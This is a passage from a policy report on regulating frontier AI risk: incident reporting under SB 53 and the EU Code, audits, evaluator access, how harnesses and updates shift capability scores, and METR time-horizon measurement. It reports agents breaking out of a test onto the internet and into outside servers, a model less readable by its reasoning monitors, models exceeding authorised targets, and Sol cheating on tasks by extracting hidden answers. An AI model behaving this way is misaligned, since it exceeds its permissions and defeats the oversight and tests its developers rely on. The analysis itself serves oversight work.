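| White | Above 3, up to 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
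| Yellow | Above 6, up to 25 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Above 25 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

The NRC then uses an "action matrix" to set its response. A plant with all green results gets the standard inspections. A single white result leads to an extra inspection, a yellow one to a broader inspection, and a red one to a much larger review of the whole plant. The NRC does not let a plant in the last column of the matrix run.

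This approach is attractive for AI because everyone knows the consequences before the results come in. After a bad quarter, a developer couldn't argue that its case was special, and a regulator couldn't quietly ignore the results. SB 53, by contrast, sets no next step for an official who reads a worrying summary.

But the NRC has advantages that an AI regulator lacks. It supervises about a hundred reactors of similar design, with decades of operating records. Engineers can calculate roughly how a failed pump changes the chance of an accident, but nobody can calculate how a 10-point rise on a hacking test changes the chance of a disaster. Colour bands for capability scores would also need new cut-offs whenever a test became too easy, and developers would have a reason to train their models to score just below the next colour.

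Indicators can also miss the worst problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The plant's performance indicators had been green, but none of them measured corrosion of the lid.

Applying the bands to capability would therefore be premature, but they could work for some controls, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for handling its most severe alerts. Suppose a regulator rated developers on the share of such alerts they handled in time: green from 95%, white from 85%, yellow from 70% and red below that. Kestrel's developer handles 178 of 200 in time, or 89%, so it is rated white and inspected.

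Even this simple indicator needs enough data. If the developer had 20 alerts and handled 18 of them in time, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 97%, which stretches from the bottom of the yellow band into the green. The developer could also improve its colour rating by labelling fewer alerts as severe. To prevent this, the regulator would have to define a severe alert itself and send inspectors to check how staff apply the definition.

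### Which incidents developers have to report

The three state laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

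The EU Code sets a lower threshold for cyberattacks. It covers any serious cybersecurity breach to which the model contributed, even if nobody is hurt. The table applies both definitions to four hypothetical incidents.

| Incident | The three states | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals Kestrel's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | 5 days |
| Kestrel escapes from a test and copies a company's private files | No report, unless the deception clause applies | 5 days |
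| Criminals direct Kestrel in an attack on a hospital, and ten patients die | Probably no report | 5 days for the breach, 10 for the deaths |
| Kestrel gets out of control and causes one death | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 10 days |

In the hospital case, the criminals were in control of Kestrel, so the clause on loss of control doesn't apply, and ten deaths are too few for a catastrophe under the law. In the case of the stolen weights, a second definition matters. SB 53 uses it for its whistleblower rules, and it also covers a theft of weights that causes only property damage.

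Critics are mostly right that SB 53's definition missed the Hugging Face breach. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and the known losses are far below $1 billion, which leaves only the clause on deception. OpenAI's agents set up a message board and reached the internet without permission, but acting without permission isn't necessarily deception. The state would have to show that the agents actively misled OpenAI to get around its controls.

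The test setting alone did not exempt OpenAI from reporting. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Lawyers could argue either side, but a reporting rule that leaves room for doubt about a break-in on 41 production servers is a bad rule. New York and Illinois have copied it. New York's regulator can consider further reporting requirements under its rulemaking power, without waiting for a new law.

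A broader definition would bring in more reports. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October about its agents' past activity, and a small state office could struggle to read a full report on each. The EU deals with this partly by asking for more detail on more severe incidents. The first report covers basic facts such as dates, harm and the chain of events. Updates follow at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, gives the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. The Commission has published a template with set fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

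Reporting deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it. They could have mattered more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took at least 29 days to report a breach it had already recorded. The EU's deadline for a serious breach is five days. But these deadlines apply to reports to regulators, and none of the incident rules compared here expressly requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model broke into.

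### The Midas Project's complaint

A second case tests the rule that developers must follow their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

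OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with the ability to act on their own for long periods. The company had concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and it said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute is partly about the framework's wording and partly about the risk assessment. If OpenAI's reading is correct, its compliance depends on a finding that a model lacks an ability, the kind of finding that tests support least well. OpenAI also wrote the framework, chose the proxy tests and picked the experts. SB 53 doesn't say who settles the meaning of an unclear framework, so in practice a court would have to decide.

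The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties in court. The law excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI would therefore need to show that its reading was right.

The threat of such suits might lead developers to write vaguer frameworks, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than a promise of a filter with a 97% block rate. Regulators can counter this by insisting on detail, and New York's wording gives them a better basis for that than California's.

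### Audits under Illinois law

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly audits of frontier developers by independent third parties, starting in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have access to technical experts in frontier model safety, so an ordinary accounting firm would have to hire or contract them.

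Auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published. The developer can make them read sensitive material on its premises and stop them from taking notes. Auditors must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls in detail. They must also explain their methods and any conflicts of interest. These requirements are much more specific than the voluntary White House Accord.

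The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate. If Kestrel's framework allowed release with a filter that blocked only 50% of harmful requests, the developer could release Kestrel with that filter and still pass the audit.

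The law entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask for access to the report also get a redacted version. The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected the state to have some, but no clause requires the developer to provide one. The AI Office in Brussels, by contrast, receives unredacted Model Reports.

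### Two Californian bills

SB 53 does not require audits. Two other Californian bills deal with outside checking, and their 2025 versions show two ways to organise it.

SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and private bodies could have updated their standards faster than a legislature. But the certifiers would have competed for clients, and developers would have preferred the least demanding one. The state would have needed to check the certifiers closely and remove those that approved unsafe models.

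AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have required AI auditors to register with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let the public report misconduct by auditors. The register would have given the state a record of who signed each audit, though it would not have set a standard for the audits themselves. Such a record would be useful if a developer had a serious accident a few months after passing an audit.

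### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit is slow for a company that releases several models a year. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work with a developer's internal systems over a longer period, could notice problems in time to act. OpenAI's pilot with four organisations uses this approach.

Nuclear regulation has a close equivalent in the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at each plant. They can enter the control room, read the maintenance records and talk to the operators, and they report to the NRC. The commission also limits how long an inspector can stay at one site, because people who work alongside the same staff for years may stop asking awkward questions.

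OpenAI's evaluators are in a much weaker position because the company limits their access and can ask for redactions. No US law compared here gives a regulator the right to hear from them directly, so a state official will learn only what OpenAI or the evaluators choose to publish, or what OpenAI includes in its filings.

The EU Code offers a partial solution. A company can arrange for external evaluators to send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office, at the same time as the Model Report. After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that the company has already shown to be safe. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business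 days.

A regulator could require embedded evaluators to send it their full findings, including anything the company asked them to cut. It would then receive at least one account that management had not edited. But the evaluators might lose some access, since staff may be less open with someone who reports to the government.

### Government tests before release

The US government also tests some models itself. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Government testers can use classified weapons knowledge that a private evaluator doesn't have, and they don't depend on the developer for income.

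The government does not disclose the criteria it applies. There are decent reasons for this, since published biology tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models on them. But without seeing the criteria, a director who hears that "the government tested Kestrel" doesn't know whether Kestrel passed anything. The testers might have spent two days on one domain with all the safeguards switched on. Companies also can't plan for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat all developers alike.

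For each model, the government could list the domains it tested, the days it spent testing, whether the safeguards were off, and whether it asked for changes before release, all without publishing its test questions. State law doesn't guarantee these disclosures. SB 53 requires a transparency report to describe the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, so a developer could mention the government's tests without giving their results.

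### What California still has to build

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, studies how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies then verify their claims. Over time, this should produce the evidence that lawmakers need for better rules.

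SB 53 relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It provides for no audits or inspectors and gives regulators no power to run tests. The attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to follow their frameworks, but first has to learn about the violation. The law relies heavily on employees to bring violations to light. It protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

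Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to strengthen its network of evaluators and assessors, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also list early choices that could shape the system for years, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

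Several contributors have changed jobs since working on the report. One writer is now at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter also worried about competition for experts. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that top researchers would otherwise prefer places such as the UK's AISI, which pays well above normal government rates and recruits much faster.

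SB 53 also makes California's Department of Technology review the law every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A computing threshold helps companies tell in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because only the developer knows exactly how much computing power it used. The law does not ask the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

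## When the system changes between reports

Kestrel can become more dangerous between two reports without retraining, for instance if staff give it a better memory. Whether the next report reflects the change depends on what its risk level describes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes a system's boundaries and operating conditions in the scope of a risk assessment. A frontier developer can draw the system's boundary in at least four places.

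### Weights, harness, product or company

The narrowest choice is to rate the weights alone. A model needs a harness to do anything, so nobody can test the weights by themselves. A risk level for the weights therefore has to mean the most that anyone could do with them. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is close to this, because OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", regardless of which tools a particular customer has. This is the level that matters if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

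A developer can also report on the model with one particular harness, or on the product that customers use, including its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. The 48% is for Sol with a test harness, so it doesn't show how often the product that customers used would have gone beyond its target.

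The widest choice is everything the company runs, including models in training and the agents its own staff use.

Suppose in one quarter Kestrel's developer leaves the model's weights unchanged but improves its memory and tightens the customer filter. The developer also triples staff use of Kestrel agents, which run without that filter.

| What the report describes | Last quarter | This quarter |
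|---|---|---|
| Weights | High for cyberattack | High for cyberattack |
| Model with its harness | 65% of break-in exercises completed | 78% |
| Product with its safeguards | $2.8 million in expected yearly losses | $2.4 million |
| Whole company | 3 incidents in 200,000 agent-hours | 9 incidents in 600,000 agent-hours |

The product figure falls because the filter improved by more than the model did. The better memory raises the number of extra successful attacks per criminal group from 1 to 1.2, but the share of persistent attackers who get through drops from 14% to 10%. The expected loss is therefore 40 × 1.2 × $500,000 × 0.10 = $2.4 million.

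Management could truthfully tell the board that Kestrel is unchanged, more capable or safer, and that the company has had three times as many incidents. Management should therefore label each row of a board report with what it describes, and keep that the same between reports. Capability results are usually most useful when they describe the model with the best harness that users could plausibly get. Safeguard results should describe the product, and incident counts should cover the whole company.

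Risk ratings also need a label for the model's access tier. CNA reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. Astra is also rated Critical, but OpenAI has released it broadly. The ratings don't show this difference in access, which could matter more to the public than any difference in capability.

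### Small updates that add up

Further training is the most obvious source of change. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A developer that retests only after a major run can miss these gains.

If Kestrel's developer updates the model every week and each update adds half a point to its break-in score, no single update looks important, but after 26 weeks the score has risen by 13 points. The developer can detect this rise by comparing each update with the last fully tested version rather than with the previous week's.

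### One model, two scores on the same day

A better harness can change a score as much as a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, the model scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies. In that harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so that Astra can build on its earlier work.

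Astra also ran at different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much computing the model spends on thinking.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is about 36 points, almost as wide as the gap between the headline scores. More effort mostly helped in the Standard harness, although Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little, and it made hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098, so a developer can't assume that computing costs will rise when capability does.

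OpenAI had already found a similar effect in Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

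OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it is correct that customers use its models with these features switched on. ARC Prize is also correct that comparing different companies' models requires a common harness, and it now publishes both results. A risk report needs the higher result because an attacker will use whatever harness works best.

Readers can easily mix up scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

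ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but a model that remembers what it has tried also does better at long cyberattacks. Outsiders can build a better harness for Kestrel after its release. The developer's last test result would then be too low, even though nobody at the company had changed anything.

### Weaker safeguards, more copies and new attackers

A safeguard can weaken because the model it protects against has improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, so the people and software that monitor the reasoning get less information from it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra's alignment results improved over the same period.

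A report should cover trends in both misbehaviour and detection, because both affect how much misbehaviour goes undetected. Suppose one version of Kestrel takes 100 serious unauthorised actions a month and the monitors catch 80, leaving 20 undetected. The next version takes 50 and the monitors catch 25, so the number undetected rises to 25 even though the total has halved. A developer therefore has to retest its monitors on each new model, even if the monitoring software is the same.

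Running more copies of a model adds work for the people and software that monitor it. If Kestrel's agents set off 200 severe alerts a week and staff can check 250 in time, the developer has capacity to spare. If it doubles the number of agents, there will be 400 alerts a week, and staff won't be able to check 150 of them in time. For software monitoring, OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they check, so four times as much activity needs roughly four times as much computing power for monitoring. A company short of computing power will be tempted to cut monitoring first.

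New attackers and jailbreaks can raise the risk from an unchanged model, and software fixes can lower it. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes, according to CNA. Once users install them, a model that relied on those flaws becomes less dangerous. Until then, an attacker who finds the same flaws can still use them.

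### How far a model can get in three months

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose that the horizon of a developer's best model doubles every four months. Between quarterly reports it grows by a factor of

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68

or 68%. If the developer's capability threshold is a horizon of 40 hours, a model at 24 hours, or 59% of the threshold, could reach it by the next report. The safety buffer for progress alone therefore has to cover the top 41% of the range.

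Even that buffer is enough only if the developer can respond instantly. If the developer needs one month to finish and report its tests, and two months to build safeguards, the buffer has to cover six months of progress instead of three. The horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 in that time, so work on the safeguards has to start when the horizon reaches about 14 hours.

The table gives the warning level (the horizon at which the developer has to act) for three doubling times. The last two columns include the three months for reporting and safeguards.

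| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Warning level for progress alone | Warning level with quarterly reports | Warning level with six-monthly reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 20 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 68% | 24 hours | 14 hours | 8 hours |
| 7 months | 35% | 30 hours | 22 hours | 16 hours |

If a developer overestimates the doubling time, its safeguards can arrive too late. A developer that reports quarterly and assumes the horizon doubles every seven months would wait until it reached 22 hours to act. If the horizon actually doubles every four months, a model that passed 22 hours just after a test would reach 40 hours about three and a half months later. The safeguards would arrive two and a half months after that.

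Assuming the fastest trend also has a drawback, because a developer that starts at 10 hours will sometimes restrict a model, or pay for protections, long before either is necessary. The developer can narrow the buffer by acting faster. With a four-month doubling time, monthly tests would raise the warning level from 14 hours to 20, and so would having the safeguards ready in advance, because each removes two months from the delay. More frequent testing alone can't raise the level above 24 hours while reporting and building still take three months.

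These buffers assume smooth growth, but a single model release can bring a large jump, such as the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. A quarterly trend would have given little warning of that jump, so a developer also needs to test new models before staff start using them.

### Testing by the calendar or after a change

A fixed test date leaves little room for argument about when a test is due. A quarterly test goes ahead even if nobody has noticed a change, so it can detect gradual improvements and new methods of attack. But after a major update it may come two months too late, and it wastes effort on models that haven't changed.

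A trigger is an event that requires a new assessment, whatever the date. Triggers bring a faster response if someone notices the event and admits that it counts as a trigger. The table compares the triggers in three company frameworks and two sets of rules.

| Framework or rules | What triggers a new assessment or report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | A new frontier model for outside release; an agent that substantially advances capability, including important ones for internal use only; a significant change in how users can access a model; an update with an unexpectedly large gain |
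| Anthropic, version 3.0 of its policy | Release of a model significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 of its framework | The first outside release of a frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| EU Code | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after further training, new tools, more computing power at use, new integrations, or a serious incident or near miss |

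The EU Code covers the most sources of change. When a company deliberately changes a model on the market and the change triggers an update, it has to finish the new assessment before users get the change. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to revise its EU reports when further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

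SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new transparency report. Kestrel's developer could set a high threshold, such as a 20-point rise on its break-in exercises. It could also argue that a better memory isn't a modification of the model, since the weights stay the same. Astra's results with two harnesses show how much capability could go unreported if developers used that argument.

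The company triggers depend on similar words, such as "significantly" and "materially", which managers must interpret. Anthropic once had a more precise rule. Its first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. It also called for tests every three months to cover improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. With a four-month doubling time, that change would raise possible growth between tests from 68% to 183%. Anthropic's current policy relies on its regular Risk Reports instead.

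The fourfold rule was easy to understand, but it measured training, and Anthropic included the calendar rule because no one could precisely measure the effect of the other improvements. A proposal from OpenAI has the same difficulty. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each set capability limit. OpenAI would set these limits with a mix of tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. For the first limit, OpenAI would focus on whether a company can still monitor its models.

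OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A better harness wouldn't change it either, because the harness doesn't alter the weights. Perplexity might help a developer decide when a training run needs a review, but the developer would need other triggers for changes in how people use the model.

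Calendar tests and triggers work better together. Kestrel's developer could run quick automated tests every month, full tests every quarter, and extra full tests after any of these events:

- a 10-point rise in a quick test since the last full one
- a new harness or a large increase in the computing power users can buy
- a 10-point fall in the share of staged incidents that monitors catch
- a doubling of agent-hours
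- a severe incident or a new jailbreak that works reliably.

The internal team that checks the controls should make this decision, as with the board's page, because managers in charge of a release would have a reason to score the rise as nine points.

### Models that nobody outside has used

A report that comes with each release describes models that customers can already use. Staff may have had a more capable model for months. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and uses each one internally for two months first. For half the year, no release report describes the most capable model in use at the company.

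Models in training are harder still to cover, because they change during the run and can act on real systems before training ends. The model at the end of a run may have skills that the version tested at the start lacked. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and every use of a model with tools, according to its August post on pacing development. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as Sol.

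Reporting before release can give earlier warning of a risk, as it did with Astra. On 7 August, 27 days before release, OpenAI first warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might be Critical. The company also extended monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools. A duty to report at release would not have required any report during those 27 days. OpenAI made the August disclosure voluntarily, so another company in the same position could have waited.

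OpenAI's two frameworks treat internal models differently. The Preparedness Framework's rules for Critical models apply even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. OpenAI's governance framework for regulators covers released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases" where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. A regulator who reads only the governance framework could miss the risk that someone steals an unreleased model and uses it for cyberattacks.

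Another option is to report on the training run itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, but calls this an aspiration for now. For Kestrel's successor, such a document could state the highest cyber score the developer expects, the access the model will have during training, and the score at which staff must stop the run. A director could then compare the forecast with the result weeks before release.

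Outside assessors are also starting to get access to some unreleased models. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will see some of OpenAI's unreleased models, as well as training data and records of flagged behaviour. This access is useful, but OpenAI chooses which models Apollo sees.

### New tiers for old models

Caputo and colleagues want developers to place a model in a tier repeatedly, from before training until after release. The first placement is a forecast. Developers can often predict a model's general ability from the computing power, data and design they plan to use, although specialised models and those that reason at length are harder to predict. If the forecast tier is high, the developer would have to protect the weights against theft from the first day of training, and staff would have time to prepare other safeguards.

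During training, the developer would test saved versions of the model to see whether the forecast was reasonable. It would test the model again after the first large stage of training and after the later stages in which developers add safeguards such as refusals. After release, a new kind of attacker or a better harness could move the model to a higher tier, and the developer would have to add safeguards until the risk was acceptable again.

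This proposal would fix the main weakness of release-based reporting, but it would be expensive. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings with both harnesses, and the 12 results on its semi-private games cost about $359,000. If Kestrel's developer had ten older models on sale, comparable runs for all of them would cost about $3.6 million for a single benchmark. The developer might have to repeat those runs for every important new harness, and evaluating dangerous capabilities requires many more tests than one.

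Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping older models with similar training data and computing power, then testing one from each group. They acknowledge that researchers still have to establish whether similar models respond similarly to new techniques. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping earlier reasoning and condensing old messages nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, while a similar change multiplied Astra's score on the semi-private games by about 1.6. These results don't refute the idea, because the games differed and Astra had less room to improve, but they do suggest that a developer should test a few models from each group before relying on one to represent the rest.

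Retiring old models is cheaper than testing them, and Kestrel's developer could withdraw any model whose sales didn't cover a new assessment. Withdrawal works only while the company controls every copy. If it has published the weights, it can still move the model to a higher tier and warn people, but it can't add safeguards to copies they have already downloaded.

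## When the test or the threshold changes between reports

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, as Aigazine reported. Two weeks later METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours without any change to the model.

A director who saw only the two numbers could conclude that the model had become weaker. METR documents its revisions unusually well, so its time horizon is a good example of how a trend can change while the model stays the same.

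### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, using a success rate of 50%. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors did most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the rest, it used estimates or times from quality checks.

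The AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever the value of β. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

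A horizon of 12 hours describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In a note on the metric's limitations, one of its main designers at METR (2026) wrote that many people overstate its precision.

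### New formulas and new tasks

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the formula, a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and gives a longer horizon. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Flat curves can also make a better model look worse. A METR researcher altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the hypothetical model strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. A report that gave both horizons would therefore have shown an improvement that was not visible in the headline 50% figure.

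METR had already expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, doubling the number that take people at least 8 hours. The table shows how this changed the estimates for three models, using the figures that METR (2026) published before the March correction, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old tasks, minutes | New tasks, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, late 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
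| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR first announced Opus 4.5's 289-minute time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was 109% longer than GPT-5's on the old tasks and 50% longer on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one would show a gain of 132%, which is larger than the gain on either set of tasks.

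The new suite also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2024, from 109 days to 89. That raises expected growth over a quarter from about 78% to about 103%, enough to change how early a developer has to start work on its safeguards. METR considers the new tasks better overall but thinks they measure a slightly different trend.

A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. The model might have trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not used them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

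The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. It found that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates, which probably makes the best models' horizons too long. METR's researcher thinks correcting this could cut those horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

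Even if time horizons are measured perfectly, the same increase can represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steep rise on the chart may partly reflect where the models were on the scale.

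### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated three results.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
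| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Each way of handling the cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving out those attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting it as success credits Sol with days of engineering work when it may only have found the answer. Finding a hidden answer takes skill that also matters for cyberattacks, but the task measures a different skill.

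The standard rule can also create a false trend. Suppose Kestrel attempts 20 long tasks. It solves 8 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 6, so it scores 40%. The developer then trains it to stop cheating, and it solves 3 of those 6 tasks honestly. The score rises to 55%, although Kestrel may have been able to solve all 11 tasks from the start.

A board report should not present any of Sol's three figures as the model's horizon. The capability row should show that METR has no reliable estimate, with all three results in a note, and the cheating should go in the row for out-of-scope actions. Directors also need to know what management relied on instead. METR concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which are a reasonable basis for a judgement but weaker evidence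 than a measured upper limit.

### Tests that models outgrow

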